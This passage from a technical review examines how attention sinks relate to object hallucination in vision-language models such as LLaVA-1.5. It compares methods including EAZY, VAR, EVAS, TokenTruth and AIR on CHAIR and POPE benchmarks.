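To test the effect more widely, Che and colleagues collected 200 COCO images that consistently made the model hallucinate, and human annotators marked the hallucinated objects. Zeroing the five most attended image tokens for each hallucinated object removed 74.17% of these objects, and the share of images with a hallucination fell from 100% to 31.73%. Zeroing eight tokens, about 1.4% of the image, removed around 80% of hallucinated objects but only about 10% of real ones. The real objects it removed were mostly small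 or near the edge of the picture.

A real object usually covers many tokens, so losing eight may leave enough to recognise it. A hallucinated object may depend on a few ambiguous tokens, as Che and colleagues propose, or it may be a weak guess that any disturbance would remove. When they replaced the same tokens with the average image token, a random one or a neighbouring one, 61% to 67% of hallucinated objects disappeared, so the effect does not depend on the unusual vector of zeros. But all these variants changed the most attended tokens. None zeroed the same number of tokens elsewhere in the image, which would have tested whether any disturbance is enough.

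Che and colleagues removed the content of tokens, which is a stronger test than comparing attention weights, though they did not measure attention contributions. Hallucinations fell by nearly the same amount whether they zeroed the language model's input tokens, the encoder's output or the original image patches, so the problem seems to begin with what the patches show.

### EAZY's results

The method built on this finding, called EAZY, has to work out which objects are hallucinated without human labels:

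1. The model writes a caption, and a language-processing tool picks out the object words.
2. EAZY zeroes the most attended image tokens for all of these words, and the model writes a second caption.
3. Objects that disappear from the second caption count as hallucinated.
4. EAZY restores the other tokens and zeroes only those linked to the hallucinated objects, and the model writes the final caption.

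When used as a detector on the 200 selected images, EAZY tests each object separately. It classified 78.8% of objects correctly, compared with 62.6% for the better of two earlier methods that need no training. The next table gives its results on 500 ordinary COCO images, with CHAIR_S followed by CHAIR_I, in per cent.

| Model | Greedy | Beam search | OPERA | EAZY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 49.6 / 14.4 | 46.3 / 12.9 | 45.4 / 12.7 | 38.8 / 11.4 |
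| Shikra | 55.8 / 15.4 | 50.4 / 13.3 | 46.2 / 13.1 | 26.6 / 8.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 32.8 / 9.1 | 33.0 / 9.2 | 34.0 / 8.7 | 26.8 / 8.3 |

The gain for LLaVA-1.5 is much smaller than the 74% removal rate might suggest. That rate comes from a test in which the researchers already knew which objects were hallucinated and had chosen images that reliably caused errors. On ordinary images, EAZY has to find the errors itself, and each new caption can introduce others.

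EAZY mainly addresses hallucinated objects in captions. On POPE's yes/no questions, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy was 84.97% with EAZY and 84.66% with plain beam search. Che and colleagues point out that such a question already names the object, and that the answer may contain no object word whose attention could be measured.

### Attention to the system prompt

Yes-bias is a form of hallucination in which a model tends to answer "yes" to yes/no questions, whatever they ask. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) traces it partly to attention on the system text, which includes the text sink at the start of the sequence. The paper cites earlier work in which the system text often received more than 70% of all attention.

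They tested this in layers 25 to 32 of LLaVA-1.5-7B by setting attention to the system text to zero and dividing the freed attention between the image and the user's question in proportion to what each already had. For example, if the system text, image and question had 70%, 20% and 10% of the attention, the image would end up with 67% and the question with 33%. In a second version, they removed the attention to the system text without redistributing it.

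The table gives accuracy, then the share of "yes" answers, in per cent. Each benchmark pairs very similar questions or images that have opposite answers.

| Benchmark | Correct share of "yes" | Unmodified | Removed only | Removed and redistributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF | 34.1 | 83.7 / 44.7 | 84.4 / 43.6 | 88.4 / 32.6 |
| HallusionBench | 42.2 | 45.6 / 89.8 | 45.7 / 89.3 | 53.3 / 59.6 |
| NaturalBench | 50.0 | 60.2 / 85.7 | 61.0 / 84.6 | 66.0 / 66.7 |
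| SugarCrepe | 50.0 | 57.5 / 92.0 | 58.0 / 91.6 | 62.8 / 85.7 |
| Winoground | 50.0 | 53.4 / 95.4 | 53.6 / 94.8 | 57.9 / 75.4 |
| MME | 50.0 | 79.0 / 42.3 | 78.9 / 41.2 | 72.8 / 29.0 |

Removing attention to the system text in these layers also removes its contribution, and accuracy changed by less than one point on every benchmark. Chan and colleagues did not measure contributions directly, but this is a good test of whether the answers depend on the system text's contribution, and apparently they do not, at least so late in the network. The benefit comes from redistributing that attention, which increases the contributions of the image and the question.

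Extra attention helped most when it went to the question on every benchmark in the table except MME. On HallusionBench, giving all the freed attention to the question raised accuracy to 58.0%, while giving it all to the image raised accuracy to 51.5%. Doubling image attention left accuracy at 46.0%. These results suggest that a lack of image attention is at best part of the cause of the yes-bias.

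Chan and colleagues suggest that attention to the system text makes the model rely on a coarse impression of its input, which is enough for many MME questions but not for finer comparisons. In support, they found that image and question vectors in the late layers became less similar after they redistributed attention.

A simpler possibility is that redistribution just makes the model say "no" more often. The share of "yes" answers fell on every benchmark, including MME, where it was already too low. Their POPE results point the same way. From the published accuracy and yes-rates, it is possible to calculate how often the model said "yes" to objects that were present and to objects that were absent:

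| POPE setting | "Yes" to present objects, before → after (%) | "Yes" to absent objects, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.1 → 80.7 | 9.3 → 3.3 |
| Adversarial | 90.1 → 80.6 | 25.7 → 10.4 |

In both settings, the model missed about 9 more of every 100 objects that were present. Accuracy rose only in the adversarial setting, where there were many more false "yes" answers to correct. A general shift towards "no" would produce this pattern even if the model had not become better at recognising objects in the image.

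The main experiments test LLaVA-1.5-7B on one-word answers, and Chan and colleagues report that such interventions have much less effect on other kinds of output. The finding therefore explains little about objects that appear late in a caption.

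## Does moving attention off image sinks reduce hallucination?

Published tests suggest that moving attention off image sinks reduces hallucination slightly at most. Kang and colleagues reasoned that image sinks receive large attention weights but pass on very little information, so a model could use most of that weight for the rest of the image. Their method, Visual Attention Redistribution (VAR), does this without training and lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR_S from 45.0% to 43.2%. Other groups report much larger reductions from methods that they also present as remedies for sinks, but most of those methods treat image sinks the same as other image tokens.

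### How VAR works

VAR changes attention weights after the softmax, separately for each text token in the question and the answer:

1. It labels every token with an activation score of at least 20 as a sink, including text tokens as well as image tokens.
2. It skips every head that gives less than 0.2 of its attention to the image.
3. In each remaining head, it calculates what share of the image attention goes to tokens that are not sinks. It selects the head if this share reaches a threshold.
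4. In the selected heads, it takes 60% of the weight on every sink and divides it among the other image tokens, in proportion to the weight they already have.

In symbols, with $V$ as the set of image tokens and $S$ as the set of sinks, VAR selects a head if

$$r_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in V \setminus S} \alpha_{ij}}{\sum_{j \in V} \alpha_{ij}} \ge \rho$$

and then changes its weights as follows:

$$\Omega_i = p \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_{ij}, \qquad \alpha'_{ij} = \begin{cases} (1-p)\,\alpha_{ij} & j \in S \\ \alpha_{ij} + \Omega_i \dfrac{\alpha_{ij}}{\sum_{m \in V \setminus S} \alpha_{im}} & j \in V \setminus S \end{cases}$$

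Here $p$ is 0.6 and $\Omega_i$ is the weight available for redistribution, which Kang and colleagues call the attention budget. The threshold $\rho$ is 0.5 for hallucination tests, 0.8 for general tests and 0.9 for tests of visual detail.

Suppose one head divides its attention as in the second column of this table.

| Token | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Text sink | 0.40 | 0.16 |
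| Image sink | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Image token A | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Image token B | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Image token C | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| All other text | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The image receives 0.30 of the total attention, including 0.20 on tokens A, B and C. Their share of the image attention is 0.20/0.30 = 0.67, so VAR would select this head in a hallucination test but not in a general one. The budget is 0.6 × (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.30. Token A holds 60% of the attention on ordinary image tokens, so it gets 60% of the budget, or 0.18.

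In this example, 0.24 of the 0.30 comes from the text sink and only 0.06 from the image sink. The text sink probably supplies most of the moved weight in many real heads too, because it usually draws far more attention than any image token. The selection rule also excludes the heads where image sinks take the largest share of image attention. If VAR took weight only from image sinks, attention to the ordinary image tokens in a selected head could rise by at most 60% with a threshold of 0.5, 15% with 0.8 and 7% with 0.9. Any larger increase must come from text sinks.

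VAR redistributes the attention budget in proportion to each token's existing weight, so a token with twice the weight of another still has twice the weight afterwards. If a head attends mostly to a patch that the model has misread, that patch gains the most. Kang and colleagues list this as a limitation, noting that the model may have seen the object incorrectly or the encoder may have misinterpreted the image.

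### Small gains on hallucination tests

Kang and colleagues tested VAR on six models. The last column gives the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 difficult questions about images, with GPT-4 grading the answers. All figures are percentages, shown before and after VAR.

| Model | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.0 → 43.2 | 14.7 → 13.8 | 51.0 → 45.1 |
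| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 20.6 → 17.3 | 6.2 → 5.1 | 44.3 → 42.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-HD-13B | 42.9 → 40.6 | 13.2 → 12.8 | 43.7 → 43.1 |
| VILA-13B | 31.0 → 29.7 | 8.8 → 8.0 | 44.7 → 42.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 30.5 → 30.1 | 8.4 → 8.2 | 44.1 → 43.5 |
| InternVL2-8B | 32.4 → 31.8 | 9.7 → 9.3 | 43.9 → 42.7 |

In a test of 500 images, the usual number, the gain would be nine captions on LLaVA-1.5-7B and two on Qwen2-VL-7B. Neither gain is convincing alone, but all six models improved. If VAR did nothing and each model had an even chance of improving, all six would improve about once in 64 tries. VAR probably has an effect on captions, but a small one.

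VAR's 0.4-point gain is also small next to the differences between laboratories. Kang and colleagues report a CHAIR_S of 30.5% for the unmodified Qwen2-VL-7B, while *Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes* reports 25.0%, a gap of 5.5 points.

On MMHal-Bench, one question is worth about one percentage point, so five of the six models improved by less than two questions, and LLaVA-1.5-7B improved by about six. The benchmark's overall score rose from 2.36 to 4.26 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and by a similar amount for every other model. It is hard to see how the score could nearly double when the hallucination rate hardly moved, so it may not be reliable evidence.

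### Two caption lengths in one table

Caption length probably explains the difference in hallucination between the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5 better than model size does. The 7B version has a CHAIR_S of 45.0% and the 13B version 20.6%. Huang and colleagues reported the same two scores using only the 7B model, 45.0% with a limit of 512 new tokens and 20.6% with a limit of 64.

Greedy decoding gives the same caption every time, so a rerun of the 7B model on the same images could reproduce Huang and colleagues' scores exactly. A 13B model would be very unlikely to match the 7B model's 64-token scores on both measures. The 13B baseline is more likely the 7B model's 64-token result, perhaps because of a copying error. Kang and colleagues do not state a token limit for the CHAIR test.

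A separate experiment confirms that 20.6% is typical of short captions from LLaVA-1.5. *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a CHAIR_S of 20.8% with greedy decoding and a 64-token limit, and 51.8% with a 256-token limit.

The 7B and 13B rows therefore should not be compared. VAR's largest relative gain on CHAIR_S, 16%, is in the 13B row, where it is unclear what is being compared. If the baseline came from another paper, the scores before and after VAR may also come from different images.

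### Fewer "yes" answers

On POPE, VAR raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's F1 score from 85.9 to 86.5 and its accuracy from 84.8% to 85.9%. The other models gained 0.2 to 0.9 points of F1. The table gives estimates, derived from F1 and accuracy, of how often each model answered "yes" about present and absent objects before and after VAR.

| Model | "Yes" to present objects (%) | "Yes" to absent objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
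| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93 → 91 | 23 → 19 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 89 → 83 | 18 → 10 |
| VILA-13B | 88 → 83 | 20 → 13 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 84 → 82 | 9 → 5 |
| InternVL2-8B | 81 → 80 | 5 → 3 |

These figures are approximate because the published scores average over several question sets. For LLaVA-1.5-HD-13B, the averages give an impossible result (more than 100% of present objects), so the table leaves it out.

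All five models said "yes" less often to both kinds of question. This removed more errors than it added, so accuracy rose. But part of the gain looks like a general shift towards "no", as in the experiment by Chan and colleagues that moved attention away from the system text. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the shift could account for nearly all of the gain. Its d′, a standard measure of the ability to tell two cases apart regardless of bias, was about 2.19 before VAR and 2.20 after.

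Visual contrastive decoding, which compares the model's output with its output for a distorted version of the picture, improved POPE scores more than VAR did. It raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 85.9 to 87.3, and adding VAR brought it to 87.6.

### Redistribution in every head breaks the model

When Kang and colleagues applied the redistribution to all heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model scored 0 on POPE, MME and MM-Vet, a benchmark of open-ended questions. Guessing would get half of the POPE questions right, so a score of 0 means the model no longer produced usable answers.

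Image sinks are unlikely to be the reason, because Kang and colleagues masked them in an earlier experiment with little effect on POPE. Unlike that masking, VAR also moves attention weight from text sinks to the image. If a head gives 0.95 of its weight to the text sink, 0.03 to ordinary image tokens and 0.02 to other text, it passes on almost nothing. Moving 60% of the text sink's weight to the image would raise the image's share from 0.03 to 0.60, and the nearly inactive head would start adding a large amount of image content to every word.

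This result depends on which layers are changed. When Chan and colleagues moved all attention off the system text in the last eight layers of the same model, its answers mostly improved.

Kang and colleagues also varied where the budget goes.

| Recipient of the budget | POPE F1 | POPE accuracy (%) | MME | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No redistribution | 85.9 | 84.8 | 1495.5 | 31.1 |
| Image tokens (VAR) | 86.5 | 85.9 | 1513.8 | 33.7 |
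| Image and text tokens | 86.2 | 85.3 | 1503.9 | 33.5 |
| Text tokens | 70.3 | 70.0 | 1497.3 | 26.7 |

Which tokens receive the reallocated attention clearly matters, since giving it only to text greatly reduced performance on POPE and MM-Vet. But this ablation always takes the attention from sinks, so it cannot show whether taking it from ordinary text tokens would produce the same gain.

Another experiment supports VAR's choice of heads. When Kang and colleagues blocked the selected heads from attending to the image, performance on POPE fell more than when they blocked random heads. Blocking the heads that VAR does not select had little effect. These results are partly expected, because VAR selects only heads that give at least 0.2 of their attention to the image, and many random heads will give it much less.

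### A rerun on captions

*Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes* (Zhang et al.) tested VAR on LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that slightly more captions mentioned an object not in the image than with plain beam search (CHAIR_S of 52.4% versus 51.0%).

However, the other scores improved. CHAIR_I fell from 15.2% to 14.5%, and recall of the objects in the pictures rose from 75.2% to 79.1%. The captions were slightly longer, which tends to raise CHAIR_S. The 0.7-point fall in CHAIR_I is close to the 0.9-point fall that Kang and colleagues found.

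Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the same 52.4% in *TokenPenalty* to argue that VAR helps with short answers but damages captions. They think tokens with massive activations are essential for using context, so taking attention from them loses information. The lower CHAIR_I and higher recall do not fit this explanation well. Both papers have the same first author, Xiaofeng Zhang, and the same scores, so they appear to report the same experiment.

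### Spreading attention in the first layers

In *Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes*, Zhang and colleagues propose Enhancing Vision Attention Sinks (EVAS, or EAH in earlier versions), which strengthens sinks in the first layers of the language model. This conflicts with VAR less than it seems to, because "sink" means something different in each method.

EVAS counts an image token as a sink in a given head if its average attention weight is above a small threshold, 0.0015 in the analysis and 0.002 in the best run. A head that spread its attention evenly over LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens would give each about 0.0017, so it would have hundreds of sinks by the lower threshold even though no token stands out. A head that put 90% of its attention on one background patch would have very few. The dense sink pattern that Zhang and colleagues describe is therefore attention spread widely over the image.

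EVAS finds the head with the most of these tokens in one early layer and copies its attention map to every other head in that layer. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this lowered CHAIR_S from 51.0% with beam search to 36.4%, and CHAIR_I from 15.2% to 9.9%. Recall stayed at 75.2%, so the improvement did not come from naming fewer real objects. Against the 47.0% baseline in a second table, the CHAIR_S reduction is 10.6 points instead of 14.6. InternVL improved by 13.4 points, but Qwen2-VL improved by only 1.9 and MiniGPT-4 by only 1.4.

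EVAS also differs from VAR in where it intervenes. Copying a head in layer 3 instead of layer 2 left CHAIR_S at 46.8%. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, massive activations first appear at about layer 2, so EVAS takes effect before the kind of image sinks that Kang and colleagues describe are fully established.

Zhang and colleagues chose the method because, in 5,000 captions, correct words had more of these widely spread heads than hallucinated words did. They do not describe adjusting for position in the caption. Their ablation compares different layers, thresholds and numbers of copied heads, and copying the top three heads did less well (44.2%) than copying the top one. A comparison with a randomly chosen head would show more directly whether the spread matters, or whether it is enough to make all heads in an early layer agree.

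### Flattening every attention score

*TokenPenalty* introduces TokenTruth, which, before the softmax, multiplies the raw attention scores by 0.9 and subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance between two tokens.

The multiplication weakens all sinks, because it shrinks large differences the most. Before the multiplication, a token whose score is 6 above another's gets about 403 times as much weight. Afterwards, the difference is 5.4 and the ratio is about 221. The method has no step that identifies sinks, so this applies to text sinks, image sinks and relevant image tokens.

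The distance penalty is harder to understand. In the formula, its slope ranges from 0.84 to 0.004 across the heads of a 32-head model. For a caption word 100 tokens after an image token, the penalty in the steepest head would be 84, which would stop that head from attending to the image at all. Yet the method is meant to keep attention to the image from fading over distance.

The code printed in the paper instead sets the distance to zero for every earlier token, so it penalizes only later tokens, which the model cannot use anyway. While the model writes a caption, there are no later tokens, so the only remaining change is the multiplication by 0.9. While processing the prompt, the code first gives later tokens some weight and then discards it, so the remaining weights sum to less than 1. Zhang and colleagues also mention a second stage that adjusts whole attention heads, but do not describe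 it in their method section.

TokenTruth lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR_S from 51.0% to 38.0% in one table and from 48.0% to 39.4% in another. Recall was 75.2% with and without it, although the text lists 82.1%. The POPE baseline also differs between the tables, so F1 improves by 7.3 points in one and 1.2 in the other. The gains were smaller on newer models, with CHAIR_S falling from 25.4% to 23.6% for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 27.2% to 23.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

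The only ablation varies the multiplier between 0.7 and 0.9 on general benchmarks. It does not test captions or separate the multiplier's effect from the penalty's. If the experiments used the printed code, mildly softening all attention was enough to produce these gains. That would fit Tang and colleagues' argument that overly concentrated attention leads to hallucination, but it would not show that image sinks in particular are the cause.

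### Moving attention from text to the image

Sun and colleagues take attention weight from text instead. Their method, Attention Imbalance Rectification (AIR), first removes attention heads one at a time and measures how much the probability of hallucinated words falls. It then adjusts the 20 heads with the largest effect, out of 1,024 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. On average, those heads give 5.1 times as much attention to text as to the image, compared with 2.4 times for all heads and 1.5 times for the heads with the least effect.

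If one of the 20 heads gives more than a set amount of attention to text, AIR multiplies its weights on text by 0.1 and its weights on image tokens by 3.5. A head with a text-to-image attention ratio of 5.1 to 1 gives 0.84 of its attention to text and 0.16 to the image. AIR changes these to 0.08 and 0.57. The printed formula does not rescale the weights to sum to 1, so the head's total weight falls somewhat, and 87% of what remains is on the image.

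AIR also has a smoothing step, which pulls the attention weights towards their average so that no token dominates. Sun and colleagues tested the two steps separately on LLaVA-1.5.

| Version | CHAIR_S (%) | CHAIR_I (%) | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 51.8 | 13.7 | 27.6 |
| Smoothing only | 48.6 | 12.1 | 28.0 |
| Text-to-image shift only | 32.1 | 9.9 | 30.5 |
| Both | 28.8 | 8.6 | 32.0 |

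AIR's smoothing step, the part closest to targeting sinks, lowered CHAIR_S by 3.2 points, while its shift of attention from text to image lowered it by 19.7. The shift raises attention to image sinks along with other image tokens. A sink with 0.05 of a head's attention would end up with 0.175, and its weight relative to other image tokens would stay the same. AIR therefore gave image sinks more attention in those 20 heads and still removed a large share of the hallucinations.

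MM-Vet scores improved as well, so the model did not seem to lose general ability. But the main results do not include caption length or recall, so shorter captions could account for part of the reduction in hallucination. Running the same shift in 20 random heads would help show whether the choice of heads matters.

### Steering attention towards a chosen region

*Sink-Aware Guided Emphasis* (Song and Yoo, 2026) uses a separate vision network to pick the region of the image that matters, then changes the attention scores of the image tokens in one layer. It adds 5 to the scores of tokens inside the region and subtracts 2 from those outside it. This method is also called SAGE, but it is unrelated to Shukla and Kira's SAGE.

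Song and Yoo designed their method after comparing attention maps for different questions about the same picture. In the early and final layers, the model attended to nearly the same few regions whatever the question was, and they call these regions prompt-invariant sinks. In the middle layers, attention followed the question, moving to a menu board for a question about the price of an espresso and to a clock for a question about the time. This pattern agrees with what Che and colleagues found in LLaVA-1.5.

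The method doesn't check whether a token is a sink. It penalises every image token outside the chosen region, and it would strengthen a sink inside it. It also raises attention to the image as a whole. Suppose a head gives 0.90 of its attention to text, 0.01 to the region and 0.09 to the rest of the image. Adding 5 to the region's scores multiplies its weight by about 148 before the softmax rescales everything, and subtracting 2 from the scores for the rest of the image divides its weight by about 7. The region ends up with 62% of the attention, the text with 38% and the rest of the image with 0.5%. Total attention to the image rises from 10% to about 62%, so any improvement could come from that increase, from the choice of region or from the loss of weight on sinks.

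For their headline scores, Song and Yoo tried every layer on each benchmark and reported the best result, which they describe as an upper bound. Even if the 32 layers differed only by chance, the best result would be about two standard errors above the average. Their scores for a layer fixed in advance are a better guide to what a user could expect.

Comparing the vision networks could be a partial control. CLIP picks the region that matches the question, while ViT and DINOv3 pick the most prominent region without using the question. If all three worked equally well, the gain would not depend on finding the region the question is about. Using a random region of the same size would be a stricter test.

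### Do the gains come from the sinks?

The table brings together the CHAIR results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in per cent.

| Method | Attention moves from | Attention moves to | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR, original test | Text and image sinks | Other image tokens | 45.0 → 43.2 | 14.7 → 13.8 |
| VAR, rerun | Text and image sinks | Other image tokens | 51.0 → 52.4 | 15.2 → 14.5 |
| EVAS | Each head's own pattern in one early layer | The pattern of the head that spreads most widely over the image | 51.0 → 36.4 | 15.2 → 9.9 |
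| TokenTruth | Tokens with high scores | Tokens with low scores | 51.0 → 38.0 | 15.2 → 11.7 |
| AIR | Text tokens in 20 heads | All image tokens, including sinks | 51.8 → 28.8 | 13.7 → 8.6 |

VAR is the only one of these methods that identifies sinks by their massive activations, and it has the smallest effect. The two may be related, but the methods also differ in how strongly they intervene. VAR may move too little attention weight to match AIR, though Kang and colleagues tried other values and found that 60% worked best.

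Experiments that remove sinks without steering the freed attention test this more directly, and they find almost no effect. In *Vision-Language Introspection*, masking the sinks changed the result only from 45.63% to 45.58%. This agrees with the earlier tests in which Fan and colleagues deleted image sinks and Chen and colleagues penalised inert tokens. The key edit by Zhang, Martin and colleagues also left accuracy about the same, even when the freed attention went to the object in question, but they did not measure hallucination in captions.

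Removing sinks can also do harm. *Look Clearly Before Answering* warns that naive removal deletes real image content along with the sinks. The risk is plausible, since Luo and colleagues found that sinks from the vision encoder contain a summary of the scene, and a few image sinks lie on objects. A method that selects tokens only by their attention weight would also remove patches that have high weights because they are relevant.

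The larger gains seem to come from changing the balance between text and image, or from spreading attention more evenly. It is not clear why more image attention should help LLaVA-1.5, since its hallucinated objects already get about as much as real ones. A stronger image signal may help before the model names an object, when it is still choosing between one that is in the image and one that is only likely to be there. Or the intervention may make the model more cautious in general, as the POPE results for VAR suggest.

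VAR's set-up could test the role of image sinks more cleanly. A researcher could use the same heads and move the same amount of weight to the same image tokens, but take it from a different source in each run. In the example head, the 0.06 would come from the image sink in one run, the text sink in a second, and ordinary text in a third, raising the attention on tokens A, B and C from 0.20 to 0.26 each time. If hallucination fell equally in all three runs, the benefit would come from the extra attention on the picture, whether or not it was taken from an image sink.
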